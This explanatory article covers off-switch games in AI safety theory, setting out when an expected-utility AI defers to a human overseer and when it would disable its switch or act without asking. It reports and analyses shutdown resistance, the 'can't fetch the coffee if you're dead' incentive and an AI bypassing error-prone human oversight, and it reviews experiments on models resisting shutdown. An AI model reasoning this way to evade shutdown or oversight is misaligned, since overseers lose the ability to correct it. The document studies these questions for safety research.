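# When would an AI let itself be switched off? The assumptions behind off-switch and oversight games

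## The off-switch game and what it assumes

An off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a shutdown decision with two players, an AI and a human. The AI is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer to the human, which means proposing the action, waiting, and abiding by the answer, even if the answer is an order to switch off. AI safety researchers use these models to work out when an AI that always picks the option with the best expected result would leave the human in control of the switch.

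*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model of this kind. It gives a short proof that an AI which aims at whatever the human wants, without being sure what that is, never does worse by deferring to the human than by deciding alone, provided the human judges correctly. How reassuring this result is depends on its assumptions, some of which are easy to miss because they don't appear as symbols in the algebra.

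### Why an AI with a fixed goal may avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This would work only if the machine couldn't resist or had no reason to. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a machine generally would have a reason. The paper's example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions in its design, will resist being turned off even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

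His later essay *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) spells out the steps. The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the number rises as the robot wins more games against good players. The robot chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games. Other things equal, an option that keeps it plugged in therefore has higher expected utility, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal.

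Suppose that finishing a job is worth 10 to the AI, leaving it unfinished is worth 0, and there is a 20 percent chance that the human will press the switch midway. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 8 and disabling it is worth 10, so the AI disables it unless doing so lowers its utility by more than 2. The calculation leaves out the human's reasons for pressing the switch. They may be excellent, but the AI still counts the press as a pure loss. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, puts it more briefly, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He was replying to people who had argued that an AI would never resist shutdown unless somebody built in an instinct for self-preservation.

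The evidence on how far existing systems behave this way is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critical review, allows that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. It discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave AI models a series of questions and told them partway through that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further questions. For twelve of the models, according to the review, most of the results could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The off-switch game also concerns an idealized AI that maximizes expected utility. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the architecture of current models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximizing expected utility, and a trained model may or may not follow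 the incentives the game describes.

### A goal the AI does not know

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky called an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) divides the problem of designing such an AI into three conditions. The AI must shut down safely when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, must neither prevent nor cause that activation, and must otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. The second condition rules out an AI that tries to get itself shut down as well as one that tries to prevent shutdown.

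Soares and colleagues started with an AI that already had a utility function and looked for something to add to it so that the AI would permit shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach could produce was an AI that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Indifference is a weak safeguard, because any small reason to prefer one option will decide what the AI does.

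Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the AI no goal of its own. The AI and the human share a common payoff, meaning they value every outcome equally, but only the human knows the payoff at the start. A game with this structure is called an assistance game. Its older name, from an earlier paper by the same four authors, is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In this game, a press of the switch is also evidence that the AI was about to do something the human does not want, and the AI has a reason to heed that evidence.

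### The moves and the payoffs

Let U be the value to the human of the action the AI is considering. U can be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0 by convention. The human knows U, while the AI has a prior, a probability distribution over the values U might take. The model is based on the assumption that the human cannot write her utility function down correctly and give it to the AI. If she could, the AI would have no uncertainty about U.

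The AI moves first. If it acts at once, the human cannot intervene. Disabling the switch or bypassing human oversight in any other way counts as acting at once. If the AI switches itself off, nothing further happens. If it defers, the human either switches it off or lets the action go ahead, in which case the AI does exactly what it announced. Both players then receive the payoff in the table.

| The AI's choice | Payoff if the human chooses "off" | Payoff if the human chooses "go ahead" |
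|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the first row, so everything turns on what the AI expects her to do there.

The AI can be ignorant about the world as well as about the human's preferences. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an AI that knew the human's utility function exactly could still plan something disastrous if it lacked a fact the human knew. In the model, both kinds of ignorance appear as spread in the prior over U.

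### The first theorem

The result needs only two numbers, both averages under the AI's own beliefs. The expected gain G is the average of U with every negative value counted as 0. The expected loss L is the average size of the negative values of U, with every positive value counted as 0. In symbols, with E for the average:

G = E[max(U, 0)]

L = E[max(−U, 0)]

Neither G nor L can be negative, and the average of U is G − L. Acting at once is therefore worth G − L to the AI, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the human judges correctly, letting the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more. Deferring to her then keeps all the gains and none of the losses, so it is worth G.

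The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better of the two other choices:

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0)

If G is at least as large as L, acting is the better of the other two, and Δ = G − (G − L) = L. If G is smaller than L, switching off is better, and Δ = G − 0 = G. Either way the smaller number remains:

Δ = min(G, L)

This is never negative, so an AI facing a human who judges correctly never loses by deferring. If the AI gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, G and L are both above zero and deferring is strictly best. These two statements make up the first theorem of the off-switch paper.

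The formula means that an AI leaning towards acting gains L from deferring, because the human vetoes bad actions, while an AI leaning towards switching itself off gains G, because the human allows good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the argument to a theorem on the value of information, which says that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. Their plots assume normal (bell-shaped) beliefs, but the proof above works for any belief with a finite average. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalized further, to arbitrary beliefs combined with arbitrary patterns of human error, and found that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics. When the human never errs, G and L are enough to determine the choice.

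### Lightning in place of the human

In the model, an AI that is content to let a human switch it off would not be equally content with other interruptions. Suppose the AI announces its action and waits, and lightning may cut its power before it can act. The action goes ahead with probability p, whatever the value of U, so waiting is worth p(G − L).

If G is larger than L, acting at once yields G − L, while waiting yields only p(G − L) on average. If G is smaller than L, switching off yields 0, while waiting yields p times a negative number. So waiting is never the better choice. It ties only when G equals L, when lightning is certain to spare an action worth taking, or when lightning is certain to stop one that is not. In every other case, the AI has a reason to put up a lightning rod if G is larger than L, or to switch itself off before the storm if G is smaller.

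A human is more likely to press the off switch when U is low, whereas lightning triggers it regardless of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the shutdown problem, as Soares and his co-authors framed it, in effect replaces the human with a chance event, and that this explains why Soares and his co-authors could get no further than making the AI indifferent to shutdown. By the same reasoning, if a human's decisions have little to do with U, the AI has little more reason to defer to them than to lightning.

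### The hotel example

Neth extends an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It does not know how much she would like the hotel, and its prior for U is uniform from −40 to 60.

The chance that U is positive is 60 percent, and the positive values average 30, so G = 0.6 × 30 = 18. The chance that U is negative is 40 percent, and the negative values have an average size of 20, so L = 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking at once is worth G − L = 18 − 8 = 10, and deferring is worth G = 18. The incentive to defer is the difference, 8, which matches the formula's value, L.

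An AI certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10 would also value booking at 10. If the only options are to book or do nothing, it behaves the same as the uncertain AI. It is well known that an AI facing this sort of decision can ignore uncertainty about its payoff and use the average, but this holds only if the AI has no way to learn more about the payoff. Once it can ask, the spread of U matters, and here it adds 8 units to the expected payoff.

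Suppose chance, such as a lightning strike, determines whether the booking goes ahead, and it goes ahead 60 percent of the time, as often as it would with the real user deciding. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, down from 18 with the real user and below the 10 that the AI gets by booking at once.

Neth also considers a more confident AI, with a uniform prior from −10 to 90, which is 90 percent sure that its user would like the hotel. The positive values average 45, so G = 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The negative values have an average size of 5, so L = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. The AI still defers, as the theorem implies, but its incentive to defer has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

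The incentive falls faster than the AI's doubt. For a uniform prior 100 units wide that reaches down to −b, b percent of the probability lies below zero and the average size of those values is b/2, so the expected loss is b²/200. Cutting b from 40 to 10 reduces the chance of a bad outcome to a quarter and the incentive to a sixteenth. The same calculation for other ranges gives the following results.

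| Range of U | Chance that U is negative | G | L | Acting at once | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 40 | 60% | 8 | 18 | −10 | 8 |
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 18 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49.005 | 0.005 | 49 | 0.005 |

The incentive, Δ, is largest when the AI is indifferent between acting and switching off, and it falls by the same amount whichever way the AI leans, if it leans equally far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this symmetry for normal beliefs too, and found that Δ rises steadily as the standard deviation grows. For a normal belief centred on zero, Δ is about 0.4 standard deviations. It falls to about 0.08 standard deviations when the mean is one standard deviation from zero, and to below 0.01 when the mean is two standard deviations from zero.

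So the theorem guarantees the sign of Δ but constrains its size very little, and a safety argument depends heavily on the size. In the second hotel case, the AI prefers deferring by only half a unit on a booking worth 40. Any factor missing from the model that makes deferring worse by more than half a unit would reverse the choice.

### What happens when the AI is certain

In the limiting case, the AI is certain that U equals some number u. If the human allows an action of that value with probability π, the expected value of deferring is πu.

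If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth u, so Δ = πu − u = −(1 − π)u. This is zero if the human is sure to approve and negative if she might refuse. If u is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so Δ = πu. This is zero if the human is sure to refuse and negative if she might approve.

An AI that is certain of U is therefore indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself if it thinks the human never errs, and prefers not to defer if it thinks she may err. If u = 40 and the human wrongly refuses one good proposal in a hundred, deferring is worth 39.6 and booking without asking is worth 40, so the AI books without asking.

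Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the same conclusion as a corollary to their theorem, but the two cases of the equation that should support it (equation 4) appear to be swapped. As printed, Δ is −U(1 − π) for negative U and Uπ for positive U. Both expressions are zero or more whatever the human does, so an AI with no doubt would never lose by deferring to an unreliable human, which is the opposite of the corollary. The proof of the paper's second theorem has a similar error about which of two terms is smaller, but its final formula is right, and neither error changes the paper's conclusions.

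"The Off-Switch Game" treats the result as unsurprising, since an AI that knows U has nothing to learn from the human's answer and can only lose by following a wrong one. But the result also holds for an AI that is certain about U and wrong. Suppose the hotel is worth −30 to the user and the AI is certain it is worth 40. She would refuse it if asked, but the AI never asks her, because it allows for that one mistaken refusal in a hundred. People want an off switch for when an AI is badly mistaken, but an AI that is confident in its mistake has no incentive to defer.

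### The cost of exaggerated doubt

An obvious remedy is to build the AI to be less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this in a model where a designer programs an AI for a customer she has not met. She knows how U varies across customers, and the AI will receive a noisy observation of this customer's U. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, then determines the posterior, the revised distribution that describes how uncertain the AI should be after the observation. The designer can make the AI more uncertain than this by having it treat the observation as noisier than it is.

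In the calculations in "The Off-Switch Game", the AI's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty, but the value it produces for the customer is highest when the spread of its belief matches the true posterior and declines beyond that point. The decline is steeper when the AI has more actions to choose among. "The Off-Switch Game" infers from this that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as the AI's decisions become more complex.

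With one possible action and a human who never errs, exaggerated doubt would do no harm, because deferring already secures the best possible result. It does harm when the human's answers are unreliable and the AI asks where it should have acted, or when the AI has to choose which proposal to make. As an example of the second case, suppose the AI can propose only one of two hotels and the user judges correctly. The AI's evidence supports a range of −10 to 90 for the first hotel and −40 to 60 for the second. Proposing the first has an expected value of 40.5, and the incentive to defer is 0.5.

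If the designer makes the AI ignore the evidence that distinguishes the two hotels, its belief about each becomes an even mixture of the two ranges, with G = 29.25 and L = 4.25. The incentive to defer rises from 0.5 to 4.25. But the AI now picks its proposal without being able to tell which hotel is better, so the user can expect 29.25 instead of 40.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A designer who wants a useful AI therefore cannot freely choose how strong its incentive to defer is, because that depends on the AI's evidence about what the human wants. Useful evidence tends to make the AI more confident, so as it gets to know its user well, it will usually have less to gain from asking her.

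### The assumptions

The proof is a single subtraction, and most of what could go wrong lies in the claim that deferring is worth G, which rests on several assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge some of these. They describe their model as a one-shot decision, leave repeated decisions and misspecified models to future work, and warn that an AI with another source of information about its objective might disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself. Neth adds that the AI must maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and have perfect access to the human's actual preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier theory on shutdown assumed that the human knows everything the AI knows.

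For the incentive, what matters is mostly whether the AI believes these things. An AI that wrongly takes the human to be infallible will still defer, and the human will bear the cost of her own mistakes. An AI that wrongly takes her to be careless may not ask. In the form that the theorem needs them, the assumptions are these:

- Correct human judgement: the human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more.
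- Free questions: proposing the action and waiting for an answer cost nothing.
- One round: the AI makes one proposal and receives one answer, and nothing afterwards depends on either.
- Bayesian expected-utility maximization: the AI ranks its options by expected value and counts on updating by Bayes' rule.
- A correct model: the AI's prior over U and its picture of how the human answers are not wrong in a way that it cannot correct by learning.
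- A human who knows all the AI knows: the AI holds no private information that bears on U.
- Common payoff: the AI and the human value every outcome equally.

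## A human who gives wrong answers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". The car has little doubt that its task is to drive safely to the school. The toddler might press the switch for any reason or none, and she would struggle to recognize a real problem with the driving. This argument depends on her limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

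The first theorem does not cover this car, because it assumes a human who approves exactly the actions that are worth taking. A human who errs refuses some good actions and approves some bad ones, so deferring to her is worth less than G. Whether the AI still defers depends on how often she errs, which cases she gets wrong, and how sure the AI already is.

### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

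The off-switch paper models error with a noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational. She lets an action of value U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The noise in her answers is set by β, which has the same units as U. When β is close to 0 she almost never errs, and as β grows her answer approaches a coin toss. If the action is worth exactly β, she wrongly refuses it 27 percent of the time. That rate falls to 12 percent at 2β and below 1 percent at 5β. She wrongly approves equally harmful actions at the same rates, so most of her mistakes concern actions that matter little either way.

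Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Then G = 8, L = 2, and acting at once is worth 6. With β = 5 the human errs 12 percent of the time. Deferring gains 8 × 0.88 from the good actions she allows and loses 2 × 0.12 from the bad ones she fails to stop, so it is worth about 6.8.

| Noise β | Error rate | Value of deferring | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8 | defer |
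| 5 | 12% | 6.8 | defer |
| 7.2 | 20% | 6 | indifferent |
| 10 | 27% | 5.3 | act at once |
| no limit | 50% | 3 | act at once |

At β = 10 the human is right almost three times in four, but the AI still does better by acting without asking her. Acting is the right choice 80 percent of the time. Because the gain and the loss are the same size here, the AI does better by asking her only if she is right more often than that.

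### The second theorem

For normal beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive to defer into two parts. If the AI's belief about U has mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, and E[π′] is its average under the AI's beliefs. C is the event that the human corrects the AI by overruling what it would have done alone. A correction is a refusal if μ is positive and an approval if μ is negative.

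The proof uses a standard identity for normal variables:

E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

The left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of deferring leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so the difference is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π]. In both cases, |μ| multiplies the probability of a correction.

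The term |μ|Pr(C) is the utility the AI would expect to lose if corrections were random, like the lightning in the earlier example. The other term is what it recovers because they are not random. If approval does not become more likely, on average, as U rises, that term is zero or negative and the AI cannot gain by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat E[π′] as a loose measure of the human's rationality. For a noisily rational human it equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. It is small when β is large, because her answers then depend little on U, and also when she is almost sure to give the same answer whatever the AI proposes.

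The theorem also holds for other smooth patterns of error. Take μ = 10 and σ = 10, and suppose the human misreads U by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. With s = 0 the two terms are 2.42 and 1.59, so Δ = 0.83. With s = 5 they are 2.39 and 1.86, and Δ falls to about 0.54. With s = 10 they are 2.20 and 2.40, so Δ is −0.20 and the AI acts without asking. Most of the change comes from the second term, because the human overrules the AI in 24 percent of cases when s = 10, compared with 16 percent when s = 0, and most of the extra corrections are mistakes.

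If μ = 0, the AI has no initial preference either way. The second term is then zero, so the AI defers to anyone whose answers track U at all. The toddler's car is at the opposite extreme, because σ is small, β is large and μ is well above zero.

### Errors at a fixed rate

Neth drops the link between errors and stakes. In his version of the hotel example, the human's answer is wrong with probability ε whether or not she would like the hotel. The AI may have misheard her over a noisy line, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

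On average, the AI that defers now collects a share 1 − ε of the gain and suffers a share ε of the loss. Deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, which is G − ε(G + L). Subtracting the value of the better alternative, as before, gives

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L)

The sum G + L is the average absolute value of U, and a wrong answer lowers the payoff by this amount on average. The AI is indifferent when ε equals min(G, L)/(G + L), and above that break-even rate it decides for itself. The rates for the hotel example are as follows.

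| Range of U | Chance that the user would like the hotel | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 75% | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 0.01% |

Neth works out the case with the range from −10 to 90 and reports the same threshold of about 1.2 percent. An AI that is 60 percent sure will defer to a human who is wrong nearly a third of the time. At 90 percent, the highest error rate it will accept is 25 times smaller. No error rate ε above zero is low enough to guarantee deference in general because, as Neth points out, the AI can always be made confident enough to stop asking.

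The threshold has another reading, which says more about what deference amounts to in these models. Let ε be 2 percent and the range −10 to 90. If the user refuses the hotel, the refusal is correct with a probability of about 84 percent. The AI still expects to gain about 2.8 by booking it, because a mistaken refusal forfeits 45 on average and a correct one saves only 5. This holds for every pattern of human error. An AI that leans towards acting has a positive incentive to defer only if hearing "no" would bring its own estimate of U below zero. It binds itself in advance to obey the refusals that would have persuaded it anyway. (Hearing an answer and then choosing freely is still a different option from deferring, as a later section explains.)

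Neth doubts that making the AI ignore the possibility of wrong answers would work. This may not be feasible, depending on how developers train the AI, and an AI that assigned zero probability to people sending misleading signals would do badly at many real tasks. His example is Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation in which players often deceive one another.

### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

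A single error rate does not distinguish a mistaken "no" from a mistaken "yes". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* separates the two. The human at the switch has only two options, so if she fails to pick the better one she picks the worse one, as a perfectly rational person would if her utility were −U instead of U. The paper therefore replaces the erring human with a rational one whose utility function is U with some probability and −U otherwise.

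The probability of a wrong answer can differ between good and bad proposals. There are four possible situations, since a proposal can be good or bad and the answer right or wrong. The human's utility matches the AI's payoff when the answer is right and is the opposite when it is wrong. The AI cannot tell which situation it is in, so it averages over all four. The model gives the human these utilities because the standard tools of game theory assume rational players, and they imply nothing about the human's motives.

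Let r be the share of good actions that the human wrongly refuses and a the share of bad actions that she wrongly approves. The value of deferring is then (1 − r)G − aL, and

Δ = min(G, L) − rG − aL

The last term of the paper's main theorem, as printed, uses the probability that the human stops a bad action. It should use the probability that she lets the action through, as the proof does. The formula above follows the proof.

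In the hotel case with the range from −10 to 90, where G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, a bias towards refusing now lowers Δ far more than a bias towards approving. A user who approves everything has r = 0 and a = 1, so Δ is 0 and the AI is indifferent between asking her and booking without her. A user who refuses everything has r = 1 and a = 0, so Δ is −40. If she catches every bad hotel but wrongly refuses one good hotel in fifty, Δ is −0.31 and the AI books without her. If she never refuses a good hotel but misses half the bad ones, Δ is 0.25 and the AI keeps asking.

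An AI that leans towards acting is therefore far more willing to defer to a human who approves carelessly than to one who is too cautious. The reverse would be safer, because the AI keeps deferring to the user who misses half the bad hotels, and half the bad bookings go ahead.

The value of deferring also depends on which bad actions the human misses. Noisily rational people make few mistakes when a lot is at stake, but some disastrous plans look fine. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so that G = 9, L = 5, and acting at once is worth 4. A noisily rational human with β = 10 wrongly refuses 27 percent of the good actions and approves fewer than 1 percent of the bad ones. She errs on 24 percent of proposals, and deferring to her is worth about 6.5.

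A second human wrongly refuses only 5 percent of the good actions, but the bad ones contain a subtle flaw that she misses 60 percent of the time. She errs on 10.5 percent of proposals, less than half as often as the first human, yet deferring to her is worth only 5.55 because she often approves bad actions, and those mistakes do the most harm. If the worst actions are so hard to recognize that approval becomes more likely, on average, as U falls, then E[π′] is negative and, by the second theorem, an AI with normal beliefs never defers.

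### Learning from a human who errs

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to the random utility function. They find it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility, and they note that the AI in that model never learns anything about her preferences. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message about it. In their game, the message is a record of the human's choices between pairs of options.

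The running example is a risotto. The human compares several pairs of butter amounts and reports which she prefers in each, and the AI uses these reports to form a probability distribution over her whole taste curve. The AI can then impose a new recipe, keep her usual one, or defer to her. The human is boundedly rational: she reasons as well as her limited abilities allow. In the basic version, random noise affects her comparisons, both in her reports and at the switch, so she picks almost at random between two dishes she likes about equally.

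Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, no other option beats deferring, whether or not the AI is uncertain. If she is boundedly rational, deferring is never optimal for an AI with no uncertainty. If the AI is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the size of the noise and the shape of the AI's beliefs.

The 2017 paper had reached much the same conclusions. The signalling game adds that the uncertainty comes from the AI's learning method. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues drew 1,000 random taste curves, gave the AI 30 noisy comparisons from each, and tried four methods of estimating the curve. One method kept only the most probable curve, which they treat as equivalent to using a neural network with no measure of uncertainty. With this method the AI never deferred, because it had discarded the information about how wrong its estimate might be. It knew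 the human's tastes no better than it did with the other methods. The three methods that kept a range of possible curves led to similar decisions, even though some of them were rough approximations.

In another version, the human cannot compare some options. She can tell two recipes apart only if their values differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise she chooses both. Deferring then has two possible payoffs instead of one, each reduced by a small penalty for imprecision. For an AI that is certain of the human's tastes, deferring is strictly worse whenever the difference in value is below the threshold.

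An uncertain AI has a lower and a higher estimate of the value of deferring to the human, and Benavoli and colleagues consider two rules for comparing these with the value of its best alternative. Under the stricter rule, the AI defers only if the lower estimate is at least as high as the alternative's value. Under the looser rule, it defers as long as the higher estimate is. Two AIs with identical beliefs about the same human can therefore differ on whether to defer to her, and evidence about her tastes doesn't settle which rule is right.

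The human may also care about several things and have no fixed way of trading them off. If she is rational about each of them, neither alternative beats deferring. If she errs and the AI is uncertain, there is no general result. Benavoli and colleagues expect such an AI to defer more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* later used the same model of human error in a game where she also tells the AI whether she wants it to shut down.

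Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human has no reason to deceive the AI, since the AI tries to maximize her payoff and a false message would only make it worse at this. The one exception they allow is when she knows that noise is about to make her choose the wrong option at the switch. She may then do better by misleading the AI in a way that cancels the mistake. They expect this exception to disappear when the two interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to future work.

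The result depends heavily on the assumption that the human and the AI share a payoff. Neth's worry about strategic lies concerns people whose interests do not fit that assumption, such as an employee who tells the office assistant what her manager would like to hear. For the AI, such a lie is a wrong answer and counts towards ε, but unlike noise, it may be most likely when a great deal is at stake.

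### How well people judge AI outputs

The human's error rate is a free parameter in the models. Several recent experiments suggest realistic values, although none involved a decision to shut down an AI.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed a set of automatic checks, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or made the code fail on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

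Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. The rate depended heavily on the difficulty of the task, ranging from 8 percent on one to 75 percent on another. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had fared.

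The study gives little support to the idea that an AI could identify doubtful answers by asking the human how sure she is. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed over defective code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. The error rate also seemed to depend on the preceding tasks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they are evidence against treating ε as a constant.

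In a controlled experiment reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The suggested limit was five minutes per answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73 percent of the answers correctly with the standard interface, and 77 percent with a new one that listed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions.

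Those averages don't show how strongly participants leaned towards approval. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but rejected only 2 of the 24 correct ones with the standard interface and none with the new one. In the terms used above, a was about 46 percent and r was between 0 and 8 percent. The new interface helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average rating from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

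In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also with twelve participants, people's accuracy in judging wrong answers ranged from 39 percent with a flowchart of the agent's steps to 65 percent with a list of requirements. The tasks were not evenly balanced between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A human who judges a proposal by how sensible the reasoning looks will be least reliable when an AI reasons plausibly towards a bad action.

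Experts also make mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) tests a system in which three AI judges rate teaching videos. Experts reviewed the ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the correct ratings. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that overseers can miss an AI's mistakes and introduce new ones. Their strictest standard for effective oversight requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone.

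Suppose a hotel user makes mistakes at the experts' rates, wrongly refusing 10 percent of good proposals and approving 56 percent of bad ones. With the range from −40 to 60, Δ = 8 − 1.8 − 4.5, or about 1.7, so the AI asks her. With the range from −10 to 90, Δ = 0.5 − 4.05 − 0.28, or about −3.8, so it does not. Almost all of the loss for this second, more confident AI comes from her refusing good hotels. It would ask her if she wrongly refused no more than about one good hotel in 200, even if she still approved 56 percent of the bad ones.

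These figures are only a rough guide to how well people would judge an AI's real proposals. Planted errors and test questions may be harder or easier to judge than real proposals, and people may look more carefully before they approve something irreversible. The experiments also limited the time and effort people could spend on checking.

### Should the AI obey a mistaken human?

One could object that the AI is right not to defer in these cases. The toddler should not control the car, and a good assistant does not cancel a trip because of a misheard word. A referee raised this objection with Neth, who notes that Milli and colleagues had also argued that an AI should not always defer to people who behave irrationally. The second theorem also supports the objection, since the AI estimates that the user would lose on average if it asked her.

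Neth agrees that the AI acts rationally given its prior, but he answers that people then have to trust the prior. The AI's refusal to defer looks acceptable from the outside if the prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning from a strange prior can have terrible results. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and Neth presumes that specifying the right prior over those preferences is about as hard.

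In the hotel example, suppose the user's value for the hotel really comes from the range −40 to 60, but the AI believes the range is −10 to 90, and the user answers wrongly 5 percent of the time. The AI calculates that asking is worth 38.5 and booking is worth 40, so it books. Asking is actually worth 16.7 and booking 10, so the AI would have asked if it had the correct prior. The user is equally reliable in both calculations, so the loss comes entirely from the AI's incorrect prior.

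By the first theorem, a human who never errs would protect against a bad prior, as long as the AI had some doubt about the sign of U. Human error removes this protection, starting with the most confident AIs, including those that are confidently wrong.

Neth also considers the reply that failures to defer might be rare. He argues that even one could be serious if the action is irreversible, as in Russell's example of an AI whose climate plan permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to expect such failures to be rare, since people constantly send misleading signals about what they want.

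## Questions that cost something

Even a human who never errs has to stop to consider the AI's proposal, and the AI has to wait while she does. Researchers who doubt that an AI should always defer give the example of a household assistant that asks permission before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. It would rarely do anything its user disliked, but she could clear up faster herself.

### When a question is worth its price

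Let c be the query cost, in the same units as U. The AI and the human share a common payoff, so c includes her time and attention as well as the delay, and both players bear it whatever she answers. With errors at a fixed rate ε, the incentive to defer therefore falls by c:

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L) − c

The AI therefore asks only if min(G, L) − ε(G + L) is greater than c. The left side is the most an answer is worth to it. For the hotel example, these are the highest costs at which the AI still asks:

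| Range of U | Human never errs | Human errs 1% of the time | Human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 12.5 | 12.25 | 11.25 |
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 7.74 | 6.7 |
| −25 to 75 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 0.09 | never asks |
| −1 to 99 | 0.005 | never asks | never asks |

A 1 percent error rate hardly changes the limit on what a question can cost before the AI stops asking in the first of Neth's two cases (−40 to 60), but it cuts the limit in the second (−10 to 90) from 0.5 to 0.09. In the second case, the AI would ask a perfect user a question that costs 0.1, and it would ask a user who errs 1 percent of the time if asking were free. It wouldn't ask that user if the question cost 0.1, so two departures from the theorem that are harmless separately can together stop the AI from asking.

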